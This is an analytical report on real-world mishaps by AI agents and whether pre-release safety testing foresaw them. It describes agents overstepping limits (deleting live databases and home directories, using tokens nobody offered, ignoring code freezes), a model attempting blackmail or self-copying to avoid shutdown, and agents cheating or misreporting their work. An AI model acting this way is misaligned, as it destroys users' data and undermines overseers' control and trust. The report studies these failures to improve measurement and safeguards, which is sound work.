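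The difference matters when designing a test based on a mishap. A designer who trusted the PocketOS confession might test whether an agent checks that a deletion is limited to staging. If the real cause was a broader tendency to delete whatever stood in the way, an agent could pass that test and still delete another company's database. A safer approach would be to reproduce what the records establish, including the credential mismatch, the misplaced token and the immediate deletion, and see what agents do.

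### What recurs

| Incident | Task | Obstacle or trap | What the agent could reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Find cheap eggs | A $20 minimum order | A saved credit card | $31.43 spent |
| Replit | Build an app for business contacts | Empty database results, according to the agent | The live database | Data recovered |
| Home directory | Probably clear project folders | None known | All the user's own files | Most of a Mac's contents deleted |
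| PocketOS | Routine work in staging | A credential mismatch | The whole Railway account | Data recovered by the host |
| 48,000 files | Rebuild a test environment | Links that looked like folders | Live files and their history | File history lost |
| Baude | Renumber pages | None known | Current teaching files | Data recovered through Dropbox |

None of these users asked for anything dangerous, but in every case the agent had access to far more than it needed for the task. Fowler's request didn't require a credit card, and Baude's agent could have renumbered his old notes without access to his current syllabus.

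It is less certain that an obstacle triggered the harmful step. The records support this for PocketOS, and Operator changed sites after it ran into a minimum order, but for Replit the evidence comes mainly from the agent. Nothing is known to have blocked Claude Code before it deleted the 48,000 files; it misunderstood something it encountered and kept going.

In four cases, someone had already tried to prevent the harmful step. Lemkin had declared a freeze, Crane's project had safety rules, the stock-options programmer had told the agent to leave the original alone, and OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before it bought anything. Answering a question from the agent would have taken each user a few seconds. Crane could have said that the volume must stay, and Fowler could have said that he was only comparing prices. The agents went ahead without asking, and the users had little chance to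 intervene. Fowler had left his computer, Baude was at lunch, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

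## Did tests published before release anticipate these mishaps?

A fair check uses only what the developer published before the mishap about the model that caused it. It also considers the harmful action, the trigger (such as an obstacle or a stray credential) and the agent's access separately. For example, a test in which agents delete scratch files from an empty project would cover the action in the PocketOS case, but not the trigger or the access. Developers sometimes also warn about a behaviour without reporting how often it occurs.

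A "no" in the table means the developer's published tests of agent safety don't appear to have included that feature. Developers also run tests they don't publish. Where it is unclear which Claude model was running, the entry is based on what Anthropic had published about its recent models.

| Incident | Model and product | Action tested? | Trigger tested? | Access tested? | Warning in prose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
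| Eggs, February 2025 | A GPT-4o-based model in Operator | Yes, purchases | Not described | Yes, it could place orders | Yes, wrong purchases |
| Replit, July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 in Replit's agent | No | No | No | Only a general remark about Claude Opus 4 |
| Home directory, December 2025 | Claude Code | No | Unknown | No | Only from OpenAI, about its own models |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor | Yes, wiping data volumes | Partly, tempting credentials | Partly, simulated production | Yes, using tokens nobody had offered |
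| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Claude Code | Yes, deleting files | No | Partly, real coding sessions | Yes, but general |
| Law notes, November 2026 | Claude, product unknown | Yes, deleting files | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, but general |

### The egg purchase

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) came out on 23 January, shortly before Operator bought Fowler's eggs. It lists model mistakes as one of three classes of risk, and its first example is buying the wrong product.

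Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected users to set, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe: the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and ordered the wrong item for food delivery.

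OpenAI then had Operator ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases that called for it, on average. OpenAI estimates that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the same reduction applies to the five serious errors, about one task in 200 would still end in one, so a person who set five tasks a day could expect a serious error roughly every 40 days. This estimate is rough, because the serious-error rate before safeguards was measured on only 100 prompts and could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, and because the card doesn't explain how OpenAI arrived at the 90%. But it is a better forecast of how often errors will occur than the rates from SABER or *OpenAgentSafety*, because the 100 prompts imitated ordinary use instead of setting a trap each time.

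Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, so it failed to ask in about 8%, which is the failure Fowler experienced. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, cited the error rates of 13% and 5%. He concluded that with confirmations users "should be able to avoid mistakes in places that matter" at least as well as they would on their own, but this is true only when Operator asks for confirmation.

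The trigger matches less well, because the wrong food order in the trial seems to have been a mistake in an order the user wanted, whereas Fowler had asked only for a price. OpenAI told The Washington Post that it was improving its detection of "ambiguous scenarios" in which Operator should ask by default, so it may have seen a gap there. Another safeguard, watch mode, paused Operator on certain sites, such as email services, if the user became inactive. Instacart was probably not one of them, since Operator carried on after Fowler had walked away.

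In Fowler's other tests that week, Operator got a date wrong on a calendar. This was a second match, because the medication reminder involved the same mistake.

### Replit's database

Two sources indicate that Claude Sonnet 4 was the model that deleted Lemkin's records. Replit's changelog entry *May 23, 2025* (2025) announced that the company's agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports, based on Lemkin's screenshots, that he was apparently using Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the larger Claude Opus 4 for cost and performance reasons.

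Anthropic had published one system card for both models that May. Its agent safety tests covered three dangers: people who use an agent's control of a computer to do harm, hidden instructions that hijack the agent, and people who ask for malicious code. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90% for safety on the malicious coding requests and, with safeguards, resisted 86% of the hijacking attempts. All three kinds of test involved an attacker or a harmful request, so none resembled the situation of Lemkin, a well-meaning user with a live database and a freeze in force.

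The closest published test was Anthropic's "impossible tasks", which gives an agent a coding problem with no legitimate solution and measures whether it admits this or cheats. An agent that cheats when it is stuck might also be more likely to break a code freeze. But when Replit's agent deleted the data, the system card's figures for this test in Claude Code were wrong. Anthropic (2025) first published the correct figures on 5 August, in a document about a later model, and amended the original card in September.

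The card had one relevant sentence in prose, but nobody could have foreseen a deleted database from it. In *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, Belshaw quotes the card's passage on "high-agency behavior", according to which Claude Opus 4 seemed more willing than earlier models to take initiative. That passage is about the other model, though, and it describes the effect in ordinary coding as "more actively helpful behavior". The extreme cases it mentions involve users engaged in serious wrongdoing.

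Anthropic could hardly have tested the agent's level of access, because Replit chose to use a shared database. According to heise online, the agent said it had run `npm run db:push`, a script whose name suggests it updates a database. A project file contained instructions for the agent to show every proposed change and wait for permission. Replit was better placed than Anthropic to test whether its agent would follow such instructions while connected to live records.

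### PocketOS's volume

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, more than two months before the PocketOS deletion. During the last stage of training, Anthropic's staff had used early versions of the model for their own work and reported anything surprising. One employee asked it to make a pull request, a proposal to change code, on the hosting site GitHub. The model wasn't logged in, so it searched an internal system, found a misplaced token that it had identified as someone else's, and used it instead of asking the user to log in.

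This closely resembles the first half of the PocketOS incident, where the agent also got around a credential problem by using a token nobody had given it. Staff also reported that the model had taken a Slack token from the computer it was running on and posted a message from the user's account.

Other reports resemble the second half of the mishap, the deletion of production data. In one case, the model thought a process it had started was broken and shut down all of the user's processes. In another, it destroyed a user's existing changes in a Git repository. Anthropic also had a second model review about 10% of the actions in its staff's Claude Code sessions, which found further cases, including some where the agent switched to overly broad permissions after narrower ones failed. The card doesn't describe an agent using a borrowed token to delete production data, but a reader could have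 anticipated this by combining the two kinds of report.

The measured results were more reassuring. Early observations of this kind led Anthropic to write more than 100 coding scenarios, some of which tempted the agent to delete jobs in bulk or wipe data volumes, the kind of storage the PocketOS agent deleted. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the runs from 1 to 10, and Claude Opus 4.6 avoided destructive actions better than its predecessor. In another test, agents using a graphical interface were given an impossible task with an obviously unwanted workaround, such as using credentials that would get past a login page. Claude Opus 4.6 used these workarounds slightly less often than Claude Opus 4.5.

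Only one of the new agent measures clearly suggested a problem. In the graphical tests, Claude Opus 4.6 used some kinds of unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models did, even when its instructions discouraged them. For example, when asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. hugobowne, in *Section 4a*, puts the model's rate of such workarounds at 31.6% under discouraging instructions in a later version of the test. This finding is relevant to Crane's written safety rules, but the PocketOS agent worked through commands, where Anthropic had found that better instructions did help. Anthropic had changed Claude Code accordingly, but Crane was using Cursor.

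The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, published on 7 April, 17 days before the deletion, gave more figures for Claude Opus 4.6, comparing it with a newer model. In one test, the agent is partway through a task in a simulated production system, with little time, no way to reach a human, and no easy way to finish without side effects. It fails if it does something destructive or gives up too easily. hugobowne, in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, reads total failure rates of 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 from the chart, so Claude Opus 4.6's destructive rate was at most 8.2%. Anthropic also took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that point, and let each model choose the next step. By hugobowne's reading, Claude Opus 4.6 chose a destructive step 40% to 48% of the time.

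### The other three deletions

Less is known about whether tests anticipated the mishaps involving the home directory, the 48,000 files and the law notes. When Claude Code erased the home directory, Anthropic's newest system card was probably the one for Claude Opus 4.5, whose abstract mentions "low rates of undesirable behavior". Two months later, Anthropic wrote that its earlier cards had mostly examined blatant cheating on coding tasks. The coding scenarios in the Claude Opus 4.6 card were Anthropic's first of their kind, and their grading instructions list `rm -rf`, the command that had emptied the user's Mac, as an action that needs caution.

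Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had published a more recent warning, about requests such as "clean the folder", in its November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A cautious user of Claude Code might have learned more from that card than from Anthropic's.

Tests of careless deletion were well established by September 2026. Anthropic's scenarios included routine file edits in which a naive approach corrupts data, which sounds a little like renumbering the pages of old lecture notes. But Anthropic's examples don't include Windows junctions, and it is still unclear how Claude came to delete Baude's current syllabus, so we can't tell whether any test reproduced the trigger.

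### Prose warnings and measured rates

Written descriptions in the pre-release test reports anticipated the kind of failure better than the measured results did. They described the token behaviour behind the PocketOS deletion, while most of the measured results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed improvement. Both the descriptions and the measurements anticipated the egg incident, but neither anticipated the Replit incident.

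The likely reason is that many of the prose warnings come from real work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a research organisation that tests advanced models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It draws 21 of them from recent Anthropic system cards, and METR believes that most of the cases it took from public documents happened in real use. Anthropic's staff could describe a token left on an internal system because it had already happened, while a sandbox designer would have to think of it in advance.

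These reports are poor evidence of how often mishaps happen, however. Anthropic collected hundreds of observations, but the card doesn't give the number of sessions behind them, so the misuse of tokens could have happened in one session in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The reports also don't show whether the rate is rising or falling. METR took one case from the Claude Opus 4.6 card and 13 from the Claude Mythos Preview card, although the newer model did better in both of the tests described above. Anthropic acknowledges that incidents increased and attributes this mainly to wider use of the model and partly to worse behaviour in its early versions.

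Measured rates allow comparisons between models, but a test can easily miss rare failures. The main behavioural audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used around 100,000 queries, built on about 750 starting instructions. Anthropic warns that this is far smaller than real use and is certain to miss some very rare failures. Even if all 100,000 queries had been independent and none had gone wrong, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 30 per million. At that rate, a product that handled ten million such queries a day might produce 300 failures daily.

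For the same reason, the PocketOS deletion doesn't show that the measured improvement was false. Claude Opus 4.6 may well have been less destructive than Claude Opus 4.5 and still have deleted one company's database.

By April 2026 Anthropic had started to combine the two kinds of evidence. According to hugobowne, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. That could still be up to 100 per million outputs, but readers can at least compare the written descriptions with an overall rate.

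### Warnings without a known mishap

Anyone who reads a system card after an accident already knows which sentence to look for. The same cards contain many other warnings, and no widely reported mishap appears to match these:

- Claude Opus 4, in extreme test scenarios, sometimes tried to blackmail people who it believed were going to shut it down, or to steal a copy of itself.
- Operator removed labels from emails in bulk.
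- Claude Opus 4.6 created a missing code repository so that it could carry out an instruction about it.
- An early version of Claude Mythos Preview published an internal user's code on a public web page.
- Asked to end one evaluation job, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview took down all the similar ones.

The last two happened to Anthropic's own staff, so they are records of mishaps as well as warnings. The others may have happened to users who never reported them. Even so, a long list of warnings will usually include one that resembles a given mishap. As an invented example, suppose a card has 20 independent warnings, each with a 10% chance of loosely resembling any given mishap. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, even if the card's writers had no foresight.

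Specific matches are stronger evidence. If each of the 20 warnings had only a 1% chance of fitting, at least one would match by luck about 18% of the time. The GitHub report shares several unusual details with the PocketOS case, including the failed login, the search, and the token that nobody had offered, so the match is hard to dismiss as coincidence. The resemblance between Operator's wrong food order and Fowler's eggs is weaker evidence, because anyone could have guessed that a shopping agent would sometimes buy the wrong thing, although OpenAI also estimated how often.

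Nobody seems to have run the check that would settle this. Someone would have to list every warning in a new card on the day it appears, decide in advance what counts as a match, and then count, over a fixed period, the warnings that came true, those that didn't, and the mishaps that no warning covered, like Replit's. The six incidents here can't replace that check because they were included only after they became news.

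### Predictions that prevent themselves

A predicted failure may also not happen because the developer acted on the warning. Operator's 13 errors came from a model without safeguards, and OpenAI added confirmations so that users would see fewer of them. It later moved Operator to a model based on o3, which OpenAI reports had extra training on when to ask for confirmation. If unapproved purchases then became rarer, the January figures would look too pessimistic, although they were correct for the model OpenAI had tested. Users can also prevent a predicted failure. hugobowne notes that Anthropic urged the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview not to run it unmonitored where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

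When a test warns of a mishap that never happens, a fix made after the test may have prevented it. This explanation is reasonable, but if it is accepted without evidence, any warning counts as correct whether or not a mishap follows. Showing that the fix prevented mishaps requires comparing agents that have it with agents that don't.

Anthropic made one such comparison inside its tests. The most serious incidents with Claude Mythos Preview involved early versions, which Anthropic then trained further. In the simulated production system, the final version took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, less often than the early version. Some scenarios in the wider audit continued real sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 or an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had behaved recklessly. Anthropic notes that this method is biased, because a new model that was just as reckless, but in different situations,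 would look safer than it was. It doesn't think the bias affected its results much.

A comparison of real use across products would be more convincing. Anthropic changed Claude Code after the staff reports about Claude Opus 4.6, but people also run the model in other products. If the warning was accurate and the change worked, the model should misuse tokens less often in Claude Code than in products that made no similar change. The PocketOS agent was running in Cursor, which fits that prediction, but a single case could easily be chance, and the comparison would need the number of sessions in each product.

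## Can public incident counts be turned into a real-world rate?

Public incident lists record mishaps but not the far larger number of episodes in which nothing went wrong, so they lack the denominator that a sandbox test has. Calculating a rate also requires an estimate of how many mishaps go unlisted, which depends on who compiles the list and what they accept.

### What each list admits

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of numbered incidents that its editors compile from news reports and other documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, actual harm or a near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The guide normally excludes failures that stay inside a test, so the deletion of an invented shop's production data by agents in the database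 study would not count as an incident.

The database also excludes most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that counts as a near miss, but if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually doesn't. By the same rule, the database would normally exclude a deletion that an agent's own sandbox blocked, so it can't show how often such safeguards stop an unsafe act.

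The OECD builds its AI incident monitor from news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. OpenAI's language models sort these events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated news, first from a summary of each event and then from the individual articles. The OECD puts the number of incidents and hazards found each day at around 10 in one place and 30 in another, so even the numerator of any rate is uncertain by a factor of three.

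METR includes only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention, and scores each one for overreach and deception. Of its 44 cases, 25 involve both. This selection rule suits a study of whether agents might evade human control, but it excludes accidental mishaps, such as an agent deleting a home directory because it got a path wrong.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is broader. Each record must quote a sentence from a source the company has retrieved. Curators separate attacks and misuse, failures without an adversary, disclosed vulnerabilities, and research demonstrations, and they mark whether a real party suffered real consequences. Readers can therefore find mishaps by selecting failures without an adversary that had real consequences, which is harder with lists that mix real harm and demonstrations. But Enkrypt AI says that the registry gives no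 base rates and that its counts depend on who publishes.

The largest of these totals for accidental damage is in Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells AI security products, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its count could still be accurate, but it can't be compared with another list's total unless both use the same rules for repeated and overlapping reports.

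### One week of deletions, counted three ways

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and within days several users reported that it had deleted their data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* covers Matt Shumer, an AI investor who lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory. *Incident 1672* covers Bruno Lemos, a software engineer who lost a production database three days later. The same four articles are the sources for both records.

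The OECD filed the deletions as a single event, titled *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*. Its software groups news coverage, so one article about several victims can produce one entry. But a single mishap could also count twice if it stays in the news for two weeks, because the monitor adds articles to an event for four days and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event.

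Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI, as saying on 16 July that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". Depending on the source, the same deletions count as one event, two incidents or a handful of reports.

Editors of the AI Incident Database usually record a new event as a variant of an earlier incident if it involves the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. Shumer and Lemos got separate records, and the causes did differ. In Shumer's case the agent got the path to his home directory wrong, while Lemos's test settings pointed to the live database. But if a hundred other people had lost their home directories in the same way as Shumer, editors would probably have recorded most of those losses as variants of his incident. Incident counts therefore understate the number of victims most for failures that happen repeatedly.

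Publicity also affects which incidents get counted. Shumer's post about his files reached 4.5 million views, according to one of the articles in the database, but a similar post by a programmer with 50 followers might have gone unnoticed. Atherton and McGregor expect their archive to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports. They expect it to underrepresent harm inside private organisations, which own many production databases.

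### When counts measure candour

METR's list shows how much a count can depend on what companies choose to publish:

| Where METR found the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Its own capability evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared a case anonymously | 2 |

METR selected the first 18 from more than 100 cheating solutions found in its evaluations, keeping the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It then searched public documents with a language-model agent and included every individual incident described in enough detail. A developer that describes its agents' misbehaviour carefully will therefore get more entries than one that summarises it in a sentence.

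All 24 public cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The news site The Decoder reports that Google and Meta also supplied models and non-public information for the risk report that METR's list accompanies. Their absence from the public cases is not evidence that their agents behave better. A customer who chose a product by these counts would avoid Anthropic largely because it had published the most, and if many customers did this, developers would have a reason to publish less. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

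The records also omit much of the information needed to tell whether two mishaps were the same failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive information such as an agent's chain of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem. Without it, two deletions may look alike even if one agent had the wrong path and the other decided to ignore an instruction.

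### How much agents are used

OpenAI has published enough user figures for Codex to show how fast exposure has grown. Codex had fewer than one million weekly users in February 2026, according to Dong's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than five million on 2 June. By mid-July, Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, had eight million users between them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) puts the combined figure at ten million by 21 July, and Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) reports about 20 million in August.

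Weekly users grew roughly twentyfold in half a year, though the later figures probably include people who only use ChatGPT Work, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. If the chance of a mishap per user had stayed the same, mishaps would also have grown about twentyfold. A rising incident count alone therefore isn't evidence that agents are becoming more dangerous.

Claude Code's mishap rate is harder to estimate. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that the tool's weekly users had doubled since 1 January but, as Amplifying notes, did not give the number. Knowing that users doubled is enough to adjust a trend in mishaps over those weeks, but not to calculate a rate.

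The number of users is also a poor substitute for the number of episodes. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users run at least three agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew almost tenfold. Mishaps per user could therefore rise while mishaps per hour of agent work fell. But about 40% of Codex turns in one week of June used no external tool, so the agent almost certainly could not have deleted anything in them.

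*AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, uses a different denominator, which is all the AI-related events that the OECD's system detects in the news. The number of reported AI incidents is increasing but remains stable as a share of those events, which suggests that incidents are growing about as fast as news about AI. This doesn't show whether individual episodes have become safer, because the number of news stories may not grow at the same rate as the number of episodes.

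### What a handful of reports could mean

The July deletions allow a rough calculation:

*rate = reported mishaps ÷ (share of mishaps reported × episodes)*

If "a handful" means five, and eight million people each ran ten episodes in the week after the release, there were five reports in 80 million episodes. The ten is a guess, and some of the eight million didn't use GPT-5.6 in Codex. Sottiaux said that the deletions most commonly happened when users had given the agent full access and had neither a sandbox nor automatic review. There is no public figure for the share of episodes run this way, so the second row of the table uses an assumed 5%. For simplicity, that row also counts all five reports as coming from those episodes.

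| Episodes counted | Every mishap reported | One in 10 reported | One in 100 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 million | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 160,000 |
| The 4 million without protection | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

The highest rate is 2,000 times the lowest. A factor of 20 comes from the choice of which episodes to count. An insurer covering all of OpenAI's customers would want the first row, while a programmer about to switch off the sandbox would want the second. The other factor of 100 comes from not knowing what share of incidents people report. Someone who loses most of the files on a computer is likely to complain, so a reporting rate of one in 100 seems too low for losses like Shumer's. It could be too high for a folder that the user restored from a backup a minute later.

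Chance adds less uncertainty than under-reporting does. With five observed events, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average runs from 1.6 to 11.7, a factor of about seven.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI said the deletions happened extremely rarely. Most people would accept that description for every figure in the table, including those in the right-hand column, where 500 users would have lost files in a single week.

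The same arithmetic explains why Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and clearly explain the coverage bias. Two products with five reported mishaps each could differ in safety by a factor of 100 if one has many more users, or users who are more inclined to complain.

### A sample of real sessions

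Logs of ordinary work avoid part of this problem because they include sessions in which nothing went wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find breakdowns in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, then had the model check each finding against the conversation. This check removed almost half of the candidates, leaving 16,118 breakdowns.

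That is about 78 breakdowns per 100 sessions, although some sessions contained several. The most common kind, at 38%, was violating an explicit constraint, as when Replit's agent ignored the code freeze. The overall rate fell over the period, while violated constraints and agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up a growing share of breakdowns, and a list of incidents could not have shown either trend.

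Most of the breakdowns were not mishaps, since 90.5% of them led to extra effort and lost trust rather than irreversible damage to a system. The remaining 9.5% can't be used as a mishap rate, because the model's severity labels matched the experts' judgement only 64% of the time. The sample also misses any damage that the developer discovered after the conversation ended or repaired without mentioning it.

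The logs may also miss the most severe incidents, because they come from developers who saved their sessions and put them in public repositories. If an agent erased an entire project, it might have erased the log too, or left the developer with nothing to publish. The sample is probably most reliable for frequent, minor failures and least reliable for disasters like the one at PocketOS.

### What a clean record proves

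Even an unbiased sample may be too small to contain a rare mishap. If an agent causes one with probability *p* in each episode, and episodes are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* episodes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* episodes without a mishap, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A developer who runs 300 clean episodes has shown only that the rate is probably below 1%. The same rule gives the limit of 30 per million for Anthropic's 100,000 audit queries.

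To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-50,000 behaviour at least once, a tester needs about 150,000 episodes. With 50,000 episodes the chance is 63%, and with 300 it is 0.6%. If users ran 80 million episodes a week, the same behaviour would occur about 1,600 times in that week.

Detecting an improvement takes more episodes than detecting the behaviour. Suppose a new model halves the rate from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. A developer would need more than two million episodes of each model to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference with a standard statistical test.

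These numbers assume that episodes are independent, which is optimistic. If an agent had done no harm in any of its 120 runs of the 24 *ClawsBench* safety tasks, the rule would give a limit of 2.5%. But if the agent behaved the same way every time it repeated a task, there would be only 24 independent results, and the limit would be about 12%. The same problem affects Tang and colleagues' sessions. Even if no production database had been destroyed in them, the rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 7,000, or about 1 in 550 if each project counts as one independent result.

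Testers need fewer episodes to catch unsafe behaviour if every episode contains a hazard. In the earlier invented example of a million episodes, agents met a hazard in 2% of episodes and acted unsafely in 0.1% of those, or 1 in 50,000 overall. A sandbox that always includes the hazard needs about 3,000 episodes to catch the behaviour instead of 150,000, but the tester then has to learn the 2% figure from real use. Incident lists can't supply it because they don't record the occasions when an agent met the hazard and acted safely.

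The rule needs an adjustment for public records. If only a share *r* of mishaps become public, an empty record after *n* episodes limits the mishap rate to about 3/(*n* × *r*). For example, if a product has 80 million episodes and no reported mishaps, and one in 100 mishaps is reported, the limit is about 1 mishap in 270,000 episodes. Without an estimate of *r*, an empty record sets no limit on the rate.

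### A record that would give a rate

Companies that run agents hold most of the missing information in their usage logs. A useful public record would give the number of episodes for each model, scaffold and permission setting, and the number of those in which the agent caused unauthorised harm, graded by severity. Companies could measure common failures from random samples of their logs. For rare failures, they would have to search all their logs automatically and estimate how many cases the search had missed.

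Some of the measurement needed for a real-world rate already exists. OpenAI measures some kinds of misbehaviour in production traffic to check its forecasts, and Anthropic has measured how agents use tools. But a log may end before anyone discovers the damage, and it may not show whether the user had a backup. Users would have to report the outcome, preferably in a report linked to the log of the same episode.

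Mandatory reporting would bring the share of severe mishaps that are reported closer to 100%. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish details such as the models involved, the conditions and the safeguards that were active. Mandatory reports should include these details too. The reports would supply only the numerator of a rate, so companies would also need to report their total number of episodes.

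American state laws on advanced AI don't require developers to publish how many episodes their agents ran, and they require reports only of critical incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". This includes deaths or injuries after a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The loss of one car-rental company's database would fall far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents.

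## How do permissions and credentials change what an agent can damage?

An agent's permissions limit how much a wrong command can destroy. The same deletion command may empty the home directory on one computer and produce only an error message on another. Permissions determine much of an agent's exposure, which users can't learn from incident lists. Users can infer little about their own risk from a test rate unless they know what their agent can reach.

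### Access modes

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex sets these limits in two layers. The sandbox mode fixes what the agent's commands can do, and the operating system enforces it whatever the model decides. The approval policy fixes when the agent must stop and ask. Three common combinations are:

| Setting | What Codex can do without asking | What a mistake can damage |
|---|---|---|
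| Read-only | Read files | Nothing, unless the user approves a command |
| Workspace access | Edit files and run commands in the project folder, with no network | Work in the project folder |
| Full access | Anything the user's account can do, including over the network | All the user's files, and remote systems whose keys are within reach |

Codex recommends workspace access for folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, and read-only access for other folders.

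Claude Code and Cursor are different products, but these settings help show what a limit could have prevented. The command that erased most of a Mac had the user's home directory as its last target. If the operating system had confined the agent's changes to the project folder, the command could still have emptied the project, but the user's photographs and documents would have survived. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database by sending a request to Railway, so cutting off the network would have prevented the deletion, but a limit on files would not.

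Limiting an agent to the workspace does little to protect the files in it. Codex does keep a few workspace folders read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's saved history, and `.codex`, which holds the agent's settings. A programmer can therefore recover work already saved to the history, but perhaps not edits made since.

### Tokens and scopes

Restricting an agent's access to local files doesn't limit what it can do with a credential on someone else's servers. A program that uses an online service usually sends a token with each request. The token's scope is the set of operations the service will accept with it, which might include reading a calendar but not changing it. The service checks the scope, but it can't check why somebody created the token or whether the program sending it should have it. If the easiest token to create has broad powers, one made for managing web domains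 can also delete a database, as happened at PocketOS.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) connects this to a problem Hardy described in 1988, in which a program holds authority from two parties and can't keep them apart. A coding agent often runs with all its user's authority. The programs it starts may also receive cloud keys through environment variables, which are settings that one program passes to the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a list of the agent's tools therefore understates what it can do. The PocketOS agent could delete databases without a special tool because it could read files and send requests.

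Developers and users can limit what an agent can access. Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts work, and on a local machine users can make chosen files unreadable to the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes standards that specify a token's permissions in detail, or tie the token to a cryptographic key so that someone who steals only the token can't use it. Tying a token to a key would help less if the agent could read the key too.

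Choosing the smallest scope can be hard because some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. It found no single smallest set for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to data such as email and files, and the competing sets always allowed different operations. For Google, the figure was 3.2%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a year of internal deployments in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences.

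### What the first Codex card set aside

When OpenAI published its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* on 16 May 2025, Codex was a cloud service that ran each agent in its own container, with a copy of the user's code and no internet connection. OpenAI listed buggy and insecure code as mistakes the agent could make, and wrote that other kinds "would be possible if Codex wasn't sandboxed". With network access, the agent might accidentally destroy data in a remote database. On a user's own computer, it might destroy data in any folder it could write to. OpenAI did not report testing either scenario.

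This was reasonable for the product OpenAI described, because the agent couldn't reach the user's original files and the user could review its changes before accepting them. But by the end of August, users could give Codex the kinds of access OpenAI had warned about. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Codex changelog* and the system cards.

| Date | Change in access | Published test of accidental destruction |
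|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cloud container without internet | None, because of the sandbox |
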